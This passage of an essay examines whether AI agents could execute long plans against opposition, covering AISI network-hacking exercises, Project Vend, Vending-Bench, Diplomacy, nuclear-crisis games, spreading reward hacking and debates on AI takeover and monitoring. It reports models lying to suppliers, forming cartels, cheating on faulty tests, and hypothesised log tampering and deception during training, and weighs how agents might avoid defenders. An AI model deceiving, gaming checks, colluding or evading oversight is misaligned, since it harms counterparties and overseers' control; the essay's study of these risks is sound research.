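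Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, though. In the more recent study of software agents described earlier, mistakes still followed mistakes far more often than they followed correct steps. An agent that has misunderstood a program may build on the misunderstanding for hours, and reasoning longer about each step will not help if that reasoning starts from a false belief.

### The AI Security Institute's exercises

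The UK government's AI Security Institute uses simulated attacks on computer networks to test whether agents can carry out a long operation from start to finish. The agent must complete early steps to reach later ones. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

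If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, 3 successes in 10 would imply 96.3% reliability per step, and 6 in 10 would imply 98.4%. Ten attempts are too few to be sure the newer version was better, but a gain of about two percentage points per step could double the success rate. At 96.3%, a run would complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure. Mythos Preview completed 22, so the difficulty was probably concentrated in some of the later steps.

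The Institute then built much harder exercises. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives the results for the hardest so far, a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

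| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the Institute had not seen in its earlier exercises. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, said the Institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer. Twelve successes in a row show that today's agents do not inevitably break down over long technical tasks. They do not prove near-perfect reliability, since a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still succeed twelve times in a row about one time in twenty.

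Agents have been less successful on other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which agents must plan a whole attack, adapt, and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in a separate test of finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

The Institute's result also came under conditions that favoured the model. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the model's safeguards against hacking were switched off, a setup error gave it a head start, and no security team was watching. The head start makes the result somewhat weaker evidence that the model can carry out the early steps. The lack of a security team matters more, because it changes the consequences of a failure.

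In the simulated network, an agent could recover from nearly every failure, losing only a little time and money. The AI Security Institute has said that its exercises lack active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. If an agent made 100 failed attempts on its way to the goal, and each had an independent 1% chance of alerting someone, it would get through unnoticed only 37% of the time. A defender who noticed could cut off the agent's access and undo its completed steps, and might do so at a time the agent could not predict. The security controls in Zero Energy were hard to get past, but they did not change while the agent worked.

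A fast agent can finish before people respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so a security team that checked its alerts the next morning would have been too late. A more skilful agent might also make fewer failed attempts that someone could notice. Nobody was watching the network in the Institute's tests, so the results don't measure how much either advantage would help.

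## AI agents dealing with people and rivals

People who notice that someone is trying to influence them can refuse, bargain harder or mislead in return, and may behave differently next time, unlike the fixed defences of a simulated network. Researchers have tested AI agents on technical work much more often than against people or other AI agents that can respond in these ways.

### CICERO and the game of Diplomacy

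In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once. Promises aren't binding, but a player can rarely advance far without another's help, so winning depends on judging whom to trust and for how long.

In November 2022 Meta announced CICERO, the first AI system to play the full game of Diplomacy about as well as good human players. Its planning engine used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do, then searched for moves that did well against those predictions. It favoured moves that resembled human play, because people stop cooperating with an ally whose moves make no sense to them. The engine passed its intended moves to a language model, which wrote messages to fit them but never chose the strategy. Filters discarded messages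 that were nonsensical or would harm the plan, and the engine used the other players' replies in its next predictions. Over 40 anonymous online games, CICERO scored more than twice the average of the human players.

CICERO succeeded more through planning than through diplomacy. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran two dozen more games with people and found that CICERO consistently outplayed them but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Its planning engine also had an advantage that is rare outside games, because the rules define every legal move and players can see everything except one another's intentions.

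Later systems rely more on language models. *DipLLM* (2025) trained one to play Diplomacy without negotiation. In each game it played one power, and copies of an opposing program played the other six. It won 22% of its games against a pool of opponents that included a weakened CICERO, whereas an equally skilled player would win at most one in seven (14%). *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) lets any language model play the full game without special training, and finds that larger models do best. There seems to be no comparable series of games in which the language models of late 2026 negotiate with strong human players.

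### A shop whose customers pushed back

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on a messaging service, while people did the physical work. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave.

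The agent found suppliers for unusual products and refused improper orders, but it lost money. It made some mistakes without any pressure from customers. When one offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. In other cases it gave in too easily, and customers talked it into discounts and free goods. They also started a craze for tungsten cubes, which the agent sold for less than it had paid.

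The agent also failed to learn from correction. An employee pointed out that a 25% discount for employees made little sense when 99% of the customers were employees. The agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It could have fixed this mistake at any time, but a correction that lasts only a few days does little to help a long plan.

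According to the second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools, such as a customer database and a display of what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before responding to a request. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

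Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects the shop may have made money despite the new chief executive. Both agents used the same underlying model, so they had many of the same blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a bad decision 10% of the time and an independent supervisor misses 10% of these. Then 1% of all decisions are bad and go uncorrected. If the supervisor shares the blind spot behind half of the bad decisions, and so misses all of those, this rises to 5.5%.

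The customers also adapted, trying other tricks when they tired of asking for discounts. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another employee persuaded the shop's agent, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. The agent then announced that a member of staff had been elected chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. Anthropic later let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the system, and they also found ways to get free goods.

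Project Vend is the best evidence in this section about long dealings with real people, but its opponents had little at stake. Anthropic absorbed the losses and reversed the worst mistakes. It suspects that many of the problems came from training models to be helpful. If so, a model trained differently might be harder to exploit. The models used in the project are also more than a year old.

A newer project, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, has AI agents devise real businesses and compete to make the most profit. In early December 2026, eight of the businesses on its page had each made zero to four sales and lost $18 to $503. These results are partial, and most new businesses spend money before they earn any, so it is too early to say how well the agents will do.

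### A simulated year of trade

Simulations let researchers repeat a long run many times. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested models on the original version of Andon Labs' simulated vending business and found that every model had runs that derailed, for example because the model forgot orders or misread a delivery schedule. Models rarely recovered from these failures.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. Each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year (3,000 to 6,000 messages) to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may overcharge, change their offers, deliver late or go out of business. A model can recover from a bad deal by finding another supplier, and its run ends early only if it fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515. The best models now work steadily through the whole year, so derailment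 no longer limits them as it did in 2025.

In the Arena version of Vending-Bench, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the three models' average final balances over six solo runs and four games against one another.

| Model | Alone | Competing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
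| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

Competition reduced the models' final balances by 12% to 27%. Part of that loss comes from sharing customers, so the loss does not measure how well the models outwitted one another.

All three models lied to suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 once cut the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were its old supplier's prices. In another run, it claimed to be paying a discounted price that a supplier had refused to give it, and the new supplier matched that price. But GPT-6 Astra made the most money without ever lying, so deception was not necessary for success. Lying may also work less well outside a simulation, where wholesalers can talk to each other or stop dealing with a customer who lies.

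Newer models do not always make more money. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than its predecessor, Opus 5. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth. The model realised that it was being tested and recalled details from the paper about the test. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It was partly right, since the designers had planned for such events, but it placed orders too small for wholesale discounts and haggled weakly. Its suspicion may not explain all of this. Still, a planner that can't tell whether the people it deals with are genuine may do worse than one that assumes they are.

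### Bluffing in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how well models predict and deceive a single determined rival. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They had 30 options, which Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. Sometimes an accident replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and its rival could not tell that this was unintended.

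In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of a rival's actions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. On the same scale, major conventional operations scored 80 and nuclear posturing scored 175. The models therefore judged fairly well how aggressive a rival would be, but often not accurately enough to tell these two actions apart.

Claude was the most effective deceiver in these games. Its low-level actions matched its public signals 84% of the time, which built trust, but 70% of its middle-level actions went further than it had announced. Its rivals could see this pattern in their record of earlier turns but did not adapt. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models.

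GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3% of the time. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, so Payne could not isolate the effect of the deadline. In one deadline game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident escalated further. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2's actions often did not match its signals, but it still predicted a conventional attack.

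GPT-5.2 may not have planned this apparent long deception from the start. Its earlier restraint was its usual behaviour, and the approaching deadline alone could have changed its choice. Either way, the reputation it had built over many turns made its opponent's last forecast worse, and the opponent had no turns left in which to recover.

The models were much less successful at making a rival back down. The opponent reduced its aggression after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options to concede or surrender, even the minor concessions. Human leaders sometimes concede, so these games are a poor guide to how people would respond to an AI system's threats.

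### Can many agents carry out a shared plan?

A large plan might need many agents working together. Human conspirators have to find allies and keep them loyal, while copies of one AI model start with the same abilities and similar tendencies. That could make them easier to coordinate but also more likely to fail together.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how bad behaviour spreads. In most of them, agents worked on a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. They could submit honest code and fail, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that passed the test, which their instructions forbade. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only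 honest work.

Cheating still spread when it was caught. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw these cheats went on to cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours over five rounds, and planted one agent that cheated persistently in each network. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating when there were no warnings, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

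A shared plan can be much more likely to fail if cheating spreads between agents. Suppose a team of twenty can finish its work as long as no more than half of its members cheat, and each has an independent 7% chance of cheating. The chance that more than half cheat is less than one in ten million. But if one agent's cheating leads nearly all the others to cheat, the plan fails whenever at least one agent starts, which happens 77% of the time. Adding agents as a safeguard then makes failure more likely, because any of them could start the cheating.

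Vaid's results don't show that such chain reactions are inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and in the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Part of the effect may come from agents learning how to pass the test rather than from treating the cheat as permitted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

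Cheating also spread among 100 Google DeepMind agents trying to prove mathematical statements. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and others learned to exploit it from a shared library of accepted proofs. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents warned others, filed complaints or boycotted the work, but had no way to stop the cheating.

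This kind of spread is harder to measure outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real cases in which agents seem to have picked up bad behaviour from messages left by others. The agents that found the messages were probably already looking for ways to cheat, and this selection effect may make the messages look more influential than they were.

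Dissenters like those in the DeepMind group would be a serious problem for a secret plan. If ten agents each had an independent 24% chance of speaking out, all ten would stay silent only 6% of the time. But if they were so alike that they always made the same choice, all ten would stay silent 76% of the time. Similarity can help a group of agents keep a secret, but it also makes them more likely to make the same mistake.

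Agents with separate interests also have trouble keeping to agreements. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. None of these experiments gave a group of agents a common goal while people tried to stop them, so the results are better evidence of how such a group might break down than of how often it would succeed.

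### The missing test

The main tests differ in how closely they resemble a long plan against opposition.

| Test | Length of a run | Who the agent dealt with | Did they adapt? | Could it retry after a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO's Diplomacy games | Hours | People | Yes | Sometimes, with a new ally |
| Office shop | A month, later many months | People | Yes | Nearly always |
| Vending business alone | A simulated year | Simulated suppliers and customers | Suppliers bargained | Yes, unless bankrupt |
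| Competing vending businesses | A simulated year | The same, plus rival AI models | Rivals did | Yes, unless bankrupt |
| Nuclear crises | Up to 40 turns | One AI model | Often too slowly | Yes, until the game was lost |
| Networks of programmers | Five rounds per problem | AI teammates | They copied one another | Yes, in later rounds |

None of these tests had a current model work for months against people with strong reasons to stop it, where a serious mistake could not be undone. There also seems to be no measure like the time horizon for work that depends on other people's consent.

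A realistic test would have to give people something serious to lose and let the agent harm them, so researchers are unlikely to run one. The tests they run instead could overstate or understate how well agents deal with people. Simulated suppliers may be easier to fool than experienced wholesalers, while Anthropic's employees spent months trying tricks that few ordinary customers would bother with.

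## Does greater intelligence overcome compounding uncertainty?

No one has tested whether a very capable planner could carry out a long plan against people determined to stop it, but each of the eight records covers part of the question. Their success rates measure different things, such as holding a capital for a week or finishing a railway on budget. The conditions in the other columns help explain who succeeded.

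| Record | Success rate | What counted as success | Did opponents adapt? | Were failures recoverable? | How many tries? | Did it need others' cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups | About half | Holding power for a week | Yes, within hours | Rarely | Usually one | Yes, from most of the army |
| American covert regime change | 39% | The American-backed side took power | Yes | Sometimes | Often several per campaign | Yes, from local partners |
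| Wars between states | 55% for initiators | Winning the war | Yes | Often, at great cost | One war, many battles | Mostly for political aims |
| Spanish conquests | Both great empires fell, but many other expeditions failed | Lasting rule | Too slowly | Sometimes, with allies' help | Many expeditions | Yes, from native allies |
| Megaprojects | 0.5% went fully to plan, but far more were finished | Meeting budget, schedule and benefits | No enemy | Nearly always, for money | Builders could redo most stages | Yes, though few refused outright |
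| Forecasting tournaments | No single rate; the best methods beat a control group by 60% | Accurate probabilities | No | Yes, by updating | Hundreds of questions | No |
| AI agents on technical tasks | About half on week-long tasks; 12 of 12 on the hardest test network | Passing a set test | No | Nearly always | Many | No |
| AI agents among people and rivals | No single rate; strong at Diplomacy, poor at first at running a shop | Points or profit | Often | Usually | Many | Usually |

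### What goes with success

Planners did better when they started close to the goal. Defence ministers and chiefs of staff succeed at coups far more often than combat officers. The Mamluks already commanded Egypt's best troops when they took power, and the foreign parties that the United States helped into office were mostly ahead before they received American money. A good position shortens the plan and provides helpers an outsider would have to recruit, though well-placed plotters may also succeed more often because they are choosier about when to act. Resources predict success less well than position does. The United States failed against neighbours it could have invaded, while Cortés succeeded after landing with a few hundred men.

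Spare time and money help builders and software agents recover from failures. For a plotter, extra time is also a danger, because it gives people more chances to reveal the plot. Ukraine nonetheless kept Operation Spider's Web secret for eighteen months.

Narrow aims help too. Armies are better at destroying things and removing governments than at changing how people behave afterwards. But building a nuclear reactor is as narrow an aim as building a solar farm, and reactor projects go much worse. Fast feedback and cheap, repeated parts seem to matter at least as much as a narrow aim.

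The cases conflict most on whether repetition improves results. Solar builders improved with practice, and the Spaniards reused a method of capturing rulers that had worked before. But American covert planners succeeded no more often in the last decade of the Cold War than in the decades before it. One likely reason is that every target country was different and its government could learn from what had happened to other governments. The planners might also have had to wait years to find out whether a new government would last.

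### The argument that intelligence has limited returns

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They doubt that it will gain a comparable lead in what they call "3-dimensional chess", meaning strategies that unfold over years and are too intricate for people to follow.

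Barak and Edelman's main analogy is with weather forecasting, where a large computer model's advantage over a rule of thumb disappears as the forecast reaches further ahead. They expect the same in business and politics, where many unpredictable people affect one another. Past some horizon, even a very sophisticated planner would predict no better than someone using a simple rule.

Suppose, for example, that a person's edge over a rule of thumb starts at 100% and halves with each month ahead, while an AI's edge starts at the same level and halves every two months. Two months ahead, the AI has 50% of its edge left and the person has 25%. This lead of 25 percentage points is the largest the AI ever has, and a year ahead it is down to about 1.5 points. One commenter on the essay described a curve of this shape, in which extra intelligence adds little at very short range, where everyone predicts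 well, or at very long range, where hardly anything can be predicted.

A year ahead, the AI in this example still has 64 times the person's edge. Whether that helps depends on what a planner can do with a very small advantage.

The other half of the argument concerns who would be competing. Barak and Edelman call a goal *short-term* if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a program or a bridge design. A *long-term* goal requires a strategy that no one can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other made up entirely of AI. The human executive can ask an adviser to explain a proposal in familiar terms, such as selling at a loss to gain market share. The AI executive might follow a strategy that has no short explanation, much as a chess program may give up its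 queen for reasons found only in a vast tree of possible moves. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would trust such a strategy, or that it would work well enough to justify that trust.

They conclude that people would lose control to powerful AI systems with long-term goals only if those systems were so much more useful than other AI that people who used only short-term systems could not keep up.

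Barak and Edelman also thought long-term planning would be hard to train because the risk of failure compounds with each step. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, just 0.6% of 100-step attempts reach a reward the system can learn from. AI agents have since become far better at long technical tasks, so either this obstacle was less serious than it looked or developers found ways around it. But a week of programming still counts as short-term under Barak and Edelman's definition if a test can grade the result, so the growth in METR's time horizons is weaker evidence against their main claim than it first appears.

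Chess raises a different doubt, about whether people will remain useful partners to AI. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since programs became much stronger, presumably because the person would now add nothing. A human executive working with an AI might also come to add nothing. Barak and Edelman could reply that they expect business to be different because chess has fixed rules and no hidden information, but their assumption that people will remain useful depends on that difference lasting.

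### Chief executives and doctors

Barak and Edelman argue that leadership depends less on information processing than other work does, and cite as evidence the test scores that Swedish men received on entering the army. The heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors averaged 7.4, about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. Members of parliament averaged 6.4 and mayors 6.2. The heads of large companies earned about three times as much as the doctors, so companies had a strong incentive to find the best people. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability these tests measure were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

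Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), called this the weakest point in the essay. He replied that chief executives are quite intelligent, and that cognitive ability takes several forms that are only modestly correlated. He added that executives also need a great deal of experience and that companies do not choose them perfectly. Someone picked for a combination of qualities will rarely be the best at any one of them.

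We can estimate how much this matters by supposing that large companies always choose their heads from the 0.1% of people most suited to the job, and that suitability and test scores both follow a bell curve. That top group would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability, so their average test score, in standard deviations above the mean, would be 3.4 times the correlation between scores and suitability. An average score of 0.85 therefore implies a correlation of 0.25, which is modest but well above zero. If companies choose less perfectly, the true correlation is higher.

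The Swedish figures also contain evidence that ability helps. The heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees averaged 5.8, compared with 6.2 at companies with 25 to 249 employees and 6.7 at the largest companies. Larger companies may simply attract abler people, so this doesn't prove that ability improves their results. But we wouldn't expect this pattern if ability made no difference to leading a complicated organisation. We can't infer from these scores what a planner far beyond the human range could do.

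Edelman, commenting as benedelman, accepted that the point about chief executives might be the essay's weakest. He wrote that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning is very hard to find, which was a major source of his uncertainty about the thesis. He added that even if smarter executives perform better, advanced short-term AI might give an ordinary executive the same benefit.

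### When a small advantage is enough

Another commenter objected that small gains in prediction can have large effects. An army that forecasts the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may win because of it, and a trader who predicts prices slightly better than the market can make a fortune.

A slight edge helps more when a planner can use it many times. Suppose a planner makes each decision correctly 51% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time, and comes out ahead if more than half of the decisions are correct. With 11 independent decisions, the planner comes out ahead 53% of the time. This rises to 74% with 1,001 decisions and about 98% with 10,001. A trader can make thousands of small, similar bets, but coup plotters make a few large decisions that they cannot repeat. A slight edge therefore helps the plotters little unless, like the army with the better forecast,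 they can choose the one moment when it matters most.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, thought that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. Chaos eventually makes knowledge of the present useless for forecasting in systems that keep returning to the same limited range of states, as the weather does. But wealth and technology can accumulate for centuries. Kosoy argued that this leaves AI plenty of room to outperform people at long-term planning.

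Barak answered that one can split such a system into a steady trend, which a simple rule predicts about as well as a complicated one, and noise that nobody can predict. This is a good argument about forecasting but a less convincing one about action, because a more capable agent could grow faster than the trend without predicting anything unusual. Money and allies are useful in many different futures, so a planner can gather them without knowing which one will happen. But gathering them attracts attention, and a rival can respond to visible growth without knowing its purpose.

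### Long-term goals without long-term skill

Christiano mainly disagreed with the assumption that people would give AI long-term goals only to benefit from its long-term planning. Such goals could also arise by accident.

In one of Christiano's examples, a company trains an AI to write software and scores it on how well the software seems to work. This rewards good code, but also code that hides its faults, for instance by altering the logs. Months later the company discovers some of this tampering and trains the system to avoid it. The system might learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that the company would later discover. In the second case it would care about events months away, even though the company only wanted a short task done. Christiano guessed "wildly" at a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly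 the methods of the time.

A system that already had a long-term goal could also behave well throughout training to keep training from changing that goal. Christiano estimated a 25% chance that this would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

Edelman thought companies would notice tampering because it would hurt their profits, and he thought even a superhuman system would struggle to hide every trace. He also argued that deception would defeat the essay's thesis only if it happened "all the time", not just often, because people could otherwise rely on the systems that were not deceptive. Christiano replied that people may be unable to tell which systems those are.

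This exchange is about what AI might want and doesn't settle how well AI can plan. Barak commented that a deceptive AI with no advantage in long-term planning would be one more power-seeking actor among many. But such an AI would have little reason to attempt an intricate ten-year plan. As one commenter pointed out, it could choose short, simple plans that use its strengths. Barak and Edelman's argument is therefore much stronger against long, intricate plans than against every way an AI might gain power.

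### Has Barak changed his view?

Barak, who now works on alignment at OpenAI as well as teaching at Harvard, does not seem to have withdrawn the 2022 argument, but his later writing gives different reasons for thinking people can stay in control. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on his blog Windows on Theory, he predicts that AI will match people's general technical abilities within two to four years and exceed them in a growing number of areas. He also concedes that a superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed if there were no other superintelligences to oppose it.

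Barak argues that an AI with harmful goals would be limited by the defenders' AI systems, as long as those systems were stronger overall. He compares this to North Korea, which has dozens of nuclear weapons and might have ruled the world with them two hundred years ago, but today is poor and isolated because other countries are stronger. He also doubts that a lack of intelligence usually holds attackers back. He thinks that more intelligence would often have helped the defenders most in attacks such as Pearl Harbor and 9/11, and that attackers who had calculated the consequences better might not have attacked at all.

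This argument does not depend on long-term planning being hard, but it does depend on the defenders' AI being reliable. In recent comments, Barak explains why he thinks it has been reliable so far. Developers regularly have one copy of a model monitor another, even though a professor would be unwise to ask a student to supervise an exam taken by the student's twin. Barak says this works because current models mostly do whatever task they are given, so a copy told to report on another copy does so. He would worry if models began to show the same long-term goals in every role, or if developers replaced many separate agents with a single system that remembered everything and dealt with everyone.

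In 2022 Barak doubted that AI would be much better than people at running companies or countries. He now also presents human control as a choice, writing that handing control to AI might make sense if people wanted only to produce as much energy as possible, but that they don't have to adopt that goal. He still regards the future beyond the next few years as "extremely uncertain", though in March 2026 he wrote on Windows on Theory (2026) that AI progress remained exponential, most visibly in METR's graph.

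### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's *capability*, or what it can do, from its *power*, or how far it can change the world around it. People often merge the two when arguing about superintelligence. A system may be brilliant at designing a bank's strategy but unable to move any of the bank's money. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people should focus on limiting power, through measures such as restricted permissions, monitoring and human approval, because this is possible even if capability keeps growing.

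Coups fit this distinction well. A chief of staff can have a better chance than a captain without being cleverer, because other officers are used to obeying him. The Spanish conquests fit it less well. Cortés arrived with no authority over anyone in Mexico and gained it by negotiating with the Aztecs' enemies. A capable planner can gain power when it has something to offer, and the people who grant that power may not see how much they are giving away.

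Narayanan and Kapoor also think people became powerful mainly through their technology, not through better brains. Barak and Edelman similarly argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he had two thousand more years of knowledge to build on. A commenter replied that achievement depends on both intelligence and resources. Resources have grown over history while human intelligence has stayed roughly constant, so history provides very little evidence about what would happen if intelligence grew too.

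*AI as Normal Technology* makes predictions that evidence could overturn. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI has since matched professional forecasters on short-range questions. The forecasting prediction still stands because AI has not outperformed them, but AI is much closer to disproving it than in 2025.

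### Which failures greater ability removes

Asking why particular plans failed makes the disagreement easier to settle. A more capable planner should make fewer mistakes, react faster, coordinate helpers better and see options that others miss. Greater capability should help less when plans fail because of hidden information, other people's free choices, chance or physical delay.

| Source of failure | Example | What a more capable planner might have done |
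|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | The CIA moved the Bay of Pigs landing far from the mountains | Recognised that the exiles had lost their escape route |
| Slow reaction | Russian troops stayed outside Kyiv in worsening positions | Withdrawn or changed the plan sooner |
| Poor coordination | American officials gave covert instructions in euphemisms | Made sure subordinates understood the plan |
| Missed options | CIA headquarters gave up in Iran a day before the coup succeeded | Seen that the Shah's decree was still useful |
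| Hidden information | The Moscow plotters did not know whether their soldiers would fire | Sounded out more officers, at greater risk of exposure |
| Others' free choices | Tsar Alexander ignored Napoleon's peace offers | Avoided needing his agreement |
| Chance | Narváez's arrival drew Cortés away from Tenochtitlan | Kept more men and allies in reserve |
| Physical delay | Nuclear plants take years to build | Chosen something quicker to build |

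Some failures are hard to classify as either avoidable or unavoidable. Russia's misjudgement of Ukraine looks avoidable, since better planners might have collected evidence that people would resist. But some of what they needed to know may not have existed yet, because many Ukrainians may have decided to fight only after seeing that their president had stayed. A more intelligent planner would be much better at discovering facts that someone already knows and that have left traces, but could only estimate the odds of a decision that nobody had made yet.

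The Bay of Pigs is also harder to classify than the table suggests. A more intelligent staff officer might have noticed that the escape route was lost and still have had to hide the American role, as Kennedy had instructed. If so, the failure came from conflicting requirements, and greater ability would have helped only if someone had used it to persuade Kennedy to drop one of them or cancel the landing.

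Greater ability also doesn't always reduce the failures in the first half of the table. In the Freeciv experiments, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts because they extrapolated growth too confidently. Copies of a capable model can also imitate one another's cheating, so many capable agents won't necessarily coordinate well.

A planner often can't remove the risk of failure that comes from hidden information and other people's free choices, but can choose a plan that is less exposed to it. This option, shown in the last column, is the best reply to the claim that these sources of failure set a firm limit. Suppose a plan has twenty steps that each depend on someone's decision, and each step has a 4% chance of failing even if the planner executes it perfectly. The plan has a 44% chance of success. If the planner finds another route with only five such steps and fifteen technical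 steps that are each 99.9% reliable, the chance rises to 80%. Ukraine made this kind of choice when it targeted parked aircraft instead of trying to persuade Russian airmen to change sides.

The planner can do this only if such a route exists, and nobody can govern a country for long without the cooperation of many people in it. No large study seems to have sorted failed plans by cause, so we can't say what share of past failures better planning would have prevented. The cases suggest that choosing what to attempt matters at least as much as carrying it out well.

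### Does replanning make long prediction unnecessary?

A planner who can correct course after each step does not need to foresee the whole route. In the comments on the 2022 essay, Barak suggested that simple plans that make measurable progress may beat very complicated ones in a chaotic world. But an AI could follow simple plans too. If it is better than people at each short stage, it could use that advantage repeatedly without predicting more than a few weeks ahead.

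Suppose random events push a plan off course by about one unit each month. Without correction, the plan will typically be six units off course after 36 months, because the sum of independent random errors typically grows with the square root of time. A planner who corrects fully each month will typically be only one unit off. If news arrives so late that four months of errors are always uncorrected, the typical error is two units, a third of the error after 36 months without correction.

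Replanning does not help with steps that the planner cannot undo. Suppose a plan has 100 steps, each with a 90% chance of success. If all 100 were irreversible, the plan would succeed less than 0.01% of the time. If only five are, it succeeds at most 59% of the time, however well the planner handles the other 95. Replanning therefore helps a lot, but the risk still compounds across the irreversible steps. Opponents can make more steps irreversible, for example by arresting a plotter who might otherwise have tried again.

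The planner also needs to know whether the plan is working, and early signs can mislead. In Iraq, a planner who adjusted the plan every week in response to the hopeful signs of 2003 could have moved steadily in the wrong direction. Better judgement would help the planner choose which signs to trust, but some consequences take years to appear, however good the planner's judgement is.

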